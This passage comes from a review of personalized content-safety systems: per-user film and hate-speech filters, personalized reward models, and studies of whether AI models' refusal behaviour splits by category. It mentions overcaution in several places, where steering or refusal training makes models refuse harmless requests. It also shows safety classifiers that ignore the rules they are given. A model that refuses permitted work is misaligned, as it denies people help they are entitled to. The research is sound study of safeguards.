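Some sensitivities are too specific for the five dimensions to capture. For these, the system uses warnings from DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers record whether a film contains things such as needles or the death of an animal. A matching warning sets the risk to 1, regardless of the other scores. Of the three designs, this combination of broad dimensions and overriding warnings comes closest to treating sensitivity as partly personal, though a phobia of jewellery would still need its own trait.

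The conversations were real requests from Reddit, but a language model inferred the traits from what users had written, and nobody asked the users what they minded. In a check of 50 film cases, annotators thought the assigned trait suited the user 93% of the time. They found that the films kept as safe reference answers respected the trait only 74% of the time, so the labels contain a fair number of errors.

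About 35% of the films in GPT-5.2's top five recommendations broke the user's limits when it had no special training for the task, compared with 1.2% for a much smaller model trained by Hao and colleagues. The smaller model found slightly fewer of the reference films in its top ten (11%, against 14% for GPT-5.2). Its low violation rate would normally be suspect because the training penalized the same violations that the test counted, but human annotators who checked two other versions of the system also found violations in fewer than 0.5% of recommendations.

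#### Filtering hate speech

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a threshold and a weight for each of ten dimensions of hate speech, including insult, dehumanization and violence. A new user starts with the population median. Several copies of a language model, instructed to act as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist, then assess each post using the user's thresholds. Another copy can imitate the user to settle disagreements, and a final copy decides whether to hide the post.

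The researchers tested the system on 100 real users from the dataset that Kennedy and colleagues had collected, comparing its decisions with the 10 to 25 ratings each user had given. They used the macro F1 score, which combines missed posts and false alarms and reaches 100 when there are neither. One filter for everyone scored 61.8, a single language model with the user's profile scored 74.5, and the full system scored 81.5. The full system missed only 2 of 752 posts that users had considered hateful, but it also hid about a third of the posts they hadn't.

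Gajewska and colleagues did not test a filter with just one personal threshold, so their results don't show whether ten thresholds are better than one. They deliberately chose about equal numbers of very strict, strict, moderate, lenient and very lenient people, based on Kennedy's single severity number. In such a group, any method that picks up overall strictness will easily beat one filter for everyone. Some of the gain may also not come from personalization. The common filter used the average of the 100 profiles, and the system already beat it after two ratings per user. Gajewska and colleagues take this as a sign that the default profile with a little feedback works much better than that average.

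The rule for updating thresholds also mixes the dimensions. When a user flags a post, the system lowers the threshold on every dimension where the post scored below it, including those unrelated to the complaint. If a user with ten ratings and a violence threshold of 0.6 flags an insulting post with a violence score of 0, the violence threshold drops to 0.43. If they instead flag a fairly violent post with a score of 0.5, it drops only to 0.57. Flagging the insulting post therefore makes the filter stricter about violence than flagging the violent one does. Posts the user doesn't flag can raise the threshold again, but only if they score well above it.

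The weights have a similar problem. They are supposed to show which dimensions matter most to the user, but they depend only on how much the scores varied among the posts the user saw. Two people who saw the same posts would get the same weights, even if they flagged different ones. So a profile with ten thresholds and ten weights can still work much like a single measure of general sensitivity.

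### Preferences as weighted sums

Chatbot developers usually rely on choices instead of ratings. People see two responses and pick the better one, and a preference model learns to give each response a score, called a reward, that predicts their choices. In the standard version, everyone shares the same rewards. The chance that a person prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

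Suppose Rater A gives a hateful image a reward of −3 and a gory one −1, and Rater B does the reverse. Then 88% of the time, each picks the image they dislike less. If half the public is like A and half is like B, people choose the two images equally often, so a shared model gives both the same reward. If 80% of people are like A, the shared model predicts that the gory image will be chosen 73% of the time, and a system that follows it will show the gory image to everyone, including people like B.

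Averaging ratings loses the same information. When half the raters give a post 0 out of 4 and half give it 4, the average is 2, just as if everyone had given it 2. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "opposition index" to tell these cases apart:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Models that predicted the index from the text often underestimated it for the most divisive posts, so a developer can't easily identify such posts without asking several people.

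Training a separate preference model for every user would take far too much data. Several designs from 2025 instead write each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few components that everyone shares:

rᵤ(a) = w₁R₁(a) + w₂R₂(a) + … + w_B R_B(a)

The equation has the same form as a factor model, with user u's weights as factor scores and the response components R₁ to R_B as loadings. For a new user, a model has to estimate only B weights, which it can do from a few choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also uses many shared parameters and only a few for each person. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle to adjustments inside the model itself.

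#### Choosing the number of components

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained versions of their model with between 2 and 50 components and kept the one that best predicted choices held out from training. This guards against fitting noise, much as parallel analysis does in questionnaire research, because extra components nearly always improve the fit to the training data but eventually worsen predictions of new choices. However, the number chosen this way depends on how much data each person has supplied, so it is a poor estimate of how many dimensions people differ on.

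The number of dimensions people seem to have also depends on which weights a model allows. In LoRe, weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with a single component everyone has the same preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one user can like what another dislikes. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, its method predicted 89% of choices with one component. LoRe predicted 51% with one component and needed two to reach 89%.

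#### Do personal weights improve predictions?

A bug in LoRe's released code casts doubt on its published results. On PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared chatbot responses, LoRe was reported to predict 71% of choices with about four examples per person, against 62.5% for a single shared model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which was which. When they fixed the bug, accuracy in their own runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general model that LoRe started from. They report that, according to correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the bug had also affected the published accuracies.

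Eldagla and colleagues then tested personal weights using partial pooling, which gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation that the model keeps small. They applied it to PRISM and to 200 users of another dataset, Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 choices each. The shared weights improved on the general model by about 3 percentage points in Community Alignment, but the personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions in either dataset. There was no gain even for the 37 people with at least 250 choices, and personal weights made predictions about 1 point worse for new users with only five choices.

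The method can find personal differences when they are large. When the researchers gave two groups of users in the PRISM data artificial, opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the original data could still contain weaker differences or differences of another form.

Most pairs of ordinary chatbot responses probably don't differ much in gore or sexual content, so people's choices between them reveal little about who minds gore and who minds sexual content. These choices are therefore not good evidence that people's sensitivities to harmful content hardly differ.

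Choices also hide some of what ratings show. If a strict person adds s to the severity of everything they rate, their ratings are all higher by s, but in a comparison of two items the strictness cancels out:

(θ₁ + s) − (θ₂ + s) = θ₁ − θ₂

The αⱼ in Kennedy's model is this kind of shift. This may partly explain why knowing a rater's identity clearly improved predictions of how offensive they would find a text, while personal weights did not improve predictions of which response people would choose. General sensitivity affects choices only if it makes people give more weight to avoiding harm relative to other qualities, such as helpfulness.

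Well-chosen pairs can reveal specific sensitivities quickly, though. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a new user compares 10 to 20 pairs of responses, each chosen to reduce the system's remaining uncertainty about that user's weights. Real users preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The experiment concerned general preferences, but the method would suit Raters A and B particularly well. A few choices between a hateful post and a gory one would separate the two raters, whereas no number of choices between more and less hateful posts would reveal B's attitude to gore. However, B would have to look at the gore unless the system described it in words.

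## Whether an AI model's caution can be changed one category at a time

A separate setting for gore is of little use to Ines if tightening it also makes the system refuse love scenes. Filters that score each category separately, such as those Microsoft and Google offer developers, largely avoid this problem because changing one threshold doesn't change the other scores. The problem is harder to avoid when the setting has to change the model that writes the text or draws the image. If that model's caution is a single disposition, adjusting any one of the four settings could change how cautious it is in all four categories.

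### AI models as test-takers

Researchers have looked for such a disposition by giving many models the same test, as if the models were people. In their study of guardrails across languages, Zhang and colleagues wrote 315 requests, nearly all harmful, and gave them in ten languages to models from five developers. Each model answered every request ten times, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the 1.9 million responses were safe. Models that were safe in one of the 18 harm categories were usually safe in the others. This produced the eigenvalue ratio of 7.37 mentioned earlier, which is close to the 7 in pattern A and far from the 1.3 in pattern B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

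The models still differed in which categories they handled worst. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.465 for the models' rankings of the 18 categories. With m rankings, the average correlation between two of them is

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

which comes to about 0.46 here. Some of the disagreement is trivial. Eight categories had average safe rates between 91.3% and 93.4%, so tiny differences can reorder them. But two models with the same overall caution can clearly have different weak spots.

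The sample is also effectively smaller than its 61 test-takers, because they are 16 models, most of them run at four levels of randomness. Two versions of one model differed in estimated robustness only about a tenth as much as two different models with similar failure rates. Versions of xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% to 11.8% for all the others. A gap like that raises the correlations between categories, just as combining two countries with different average sensitivities can make it look as if there is a general factor.

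The lower ratio on a second set of prompts (3.31) may be weak evidence against a single dimension, because the models answered each of those prompts only once. When Zhang and colleagues simulated data with one true factor, the largest component explained 73% of the variance with ten answers per prompt but only 24% with one.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, came to the opposite conclusion. They examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages several tests into one score. Three of its four refusal tests had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which were too high to separate the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. They analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

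To count the factors, the researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest and checked how well each model predicted the hidden part. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what happened. The best one-factor model had a log-loss of 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72% (e^−0.322). A model with one factor for each type of request had a log-loss of 0.258, or about 77%. A model with seven factors, one for each area of harm, such as cybercrime or harassment, did only slightly better (0.255).

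The three factors are related but distinct. Caution about direct requests correlated at 0.785 with caution about requests in context and at 0.451 with caution about copyright. By Sheppard's theorem, about 21% of models would be above the median for either direct requests or requests in context and below it for the other, compared with 35% for direct requests and copyright. Stewart and colleagues think copyright is the most distinct factor because reproducing a text depends mostly on what the model memorized in training.

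Without the copyright items, two factors still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. Even that small gain is uncertain because, on the full data, the same kind of one-factor model had fitted worse than a simpler special case of itself, which suggests that the estimation procedure did not work well for it.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
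|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | 61 versions of 16 models, all closed | 81 models, 33 of them with downloadable weights |
| Items | 315 requests in ten languages | 398 requests in English |
| Type of request | Nearly all seek harmful help | Harmful help and copyrighted text |
| Test for one factor | First eigenvalue more than 3 times the second | Extra factors don't improve predictions |
| Conclusion | Mainly one dimension | More than one dimension |

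Much of the disagreement may come from using different tests. The correlations between the three HarmBench factors have eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The first is 3.9 times the second, so the HarmBench results would pass the test that Zhang and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because their study analysed individual requests, not factors. Both sets of results are compatible with a large general factor alongside smaller ones that still improve predictions.

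The choice of items can also affect the results, as it does in questionnaires, and only HarmBench includes copyright requests. Using ten languages could also strengthen the correlations between categories, because a model that is weak in Javanese may do worse on every kind of request in that language. Running both tests on the same responses would show how much each difference matters.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. The two developers' results differed on 13 items among models with the same overall caution, but on only one item among models with the same caution about a given type of request. Some apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining several kinds of caution into one score. However, the separate scores for each type of request could also hide real differences, because Stewart and colleagues calculated them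 from the same items they were testing.

### What correlations between models leave open

Developers who work hard on safety probably train their models to refuse many kinds of harm, so models that are cautious about one category tend to be cautious about others. This correlation across models doesn't show whether someone can make one particular model stricter about gore without changing its caution about other categories.

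Conversely, caution about sex and caution about violence could be uncorrelated across models even if tightening one also tightened the other within each model. The correlations are also not evidence about people's sensitivities.

### Adjusting one kind of refusal

To test whether a model's categories are separable, researchers have to change one and measure the others. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a model with a separate control for each of several kinds of refusal. Changing one control had little effect on the other kinds, except where the categories overlapped. For example, requests that treat the model as a person resembled requests in other categories, and the model often misclassified them.

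Other methods have more effect outside the category they target. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals due to danger. Strengthening the internal signal for either kind generally made models refuse more of both kinds of harmless request. The effect was largest in Llama models and smallest in Gemma models. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that training a model only on examples of refusal made it refuse nearly all harmful requests in the chosen category, but also many harmless ones.

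Some spill-over would be tolerable if designers could predict it. Suppose there are four settings, one per category, and raising any one by 1 also makes the model 0.3 stricter about each of the other three categories. To make the model 1 stricter about gore and no stricter about the other categories, the software could raise the gore setting by 1.20 and lower each of the others by 0.23. If the spill-over were a full 1, no combination of settings would work, because all four would have the same effect. Designers would also have to measure the spill-over again for each new model, since it differs between model families.

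### Models that follow a written policy

Another approach is to describe the limits in words. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a customer's written rules. Such rules can make finer distinctions than a list of banned categories like the one Lei and colleagues' image generator uses. For example, a game studio might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. During training, the same request appeared with different rules, so the model had to learn that the right answer depended on them.

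The table shows how a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to 3,200 test requests. The new categories were weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of the training.

| Share of responses | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories, before training | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Familiar categories, after training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New categories, before training | 14.7% | 2.9% |
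| New categories, after training | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The model became much more useful to customers with looser rules, but it also broke those rules more often. For each extra violation, it gave about nine more helpful, allowed answers in familiar categories and five or six more in new ones. The violations include any banned content, so they don't show exactly how much permission for one category spilled over into another. But in a separate test with human judges, the model had particular trouble with mixed requests, such as a sword fight and a sex scene when only violence was allowed.

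OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a separate model from the chatbot and applies a developer's written content policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it takes the policy and a piece of content as input and reasons step by step to decide how the policy applies. Ordinary classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so developers have to retrain them when it changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can rewrite the section on gore without retraining the model or changing the section on sex.

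A policy's verdicts may change even if its wording doesn't, especially when the model applies several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models they were built from. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each would give a score of about 46%. The test doesn't show whether editing one policy changes the verdicts under the others.

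The same report does measure, by category, one side effect of training the models to apply policies. OpenAI tested them as ordinary chatbots, a use it advises against, before and after that training. In the harder of its two main tests, the larger model's share of safe answers fell from 95.0% to 86.4% for requests showing an intent to self-harm and from 83.2% to 76.7% for threatening harassment, but rose from 88.8% to 92.5% for personal data. Training for a different task therefore changed the model's caution by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the category.

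Judging one rule at a time seems to help. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The table shows how often the larger gpt-oss-safeguard identified exactly the right set:

| | All rules at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
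| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Some of the gain from judging one rule at a time came from giving the model the relevant context already organized. The stronger GPT-5.5 found the exact set for 35.3% of policies with exceptions when it read all the rules at once, and for 51.5% when it judged them one at a time. Separate checks cost more, but they suit a design in which each category has its own setting.

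A setting also has to change the verdict when it should. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge the same image correctly under policies that allowed or banned it, such as one that permits medical nudity and one for families that doesn't. On the main score, models earned credit only for getting such reversals right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on pairs of opposing policies scored 72.1. Newer commercial models may do better than the ones tested, but the result suggests that training on such reversals matters more than size.

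Some fast safety classifiers barely use the rules they are given. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested such classifiers, mainly on written regulations, and found that removing or replacing the relevant rule left accuracy unchanged. One classifier correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet hardly changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. Models that reasoned step by step did respond to the change, but they are slower.

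*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster alternative that finds the relevant policy in a tree of policies, then judges the case under it. The process takes about a quarter of a second and finds the right policy 93% of the time. The errors in the other 7% matter when each category has its own setting. If a similar system for images filed a photograph of a wound under fighting, it would not apply Ines's setting for gore.
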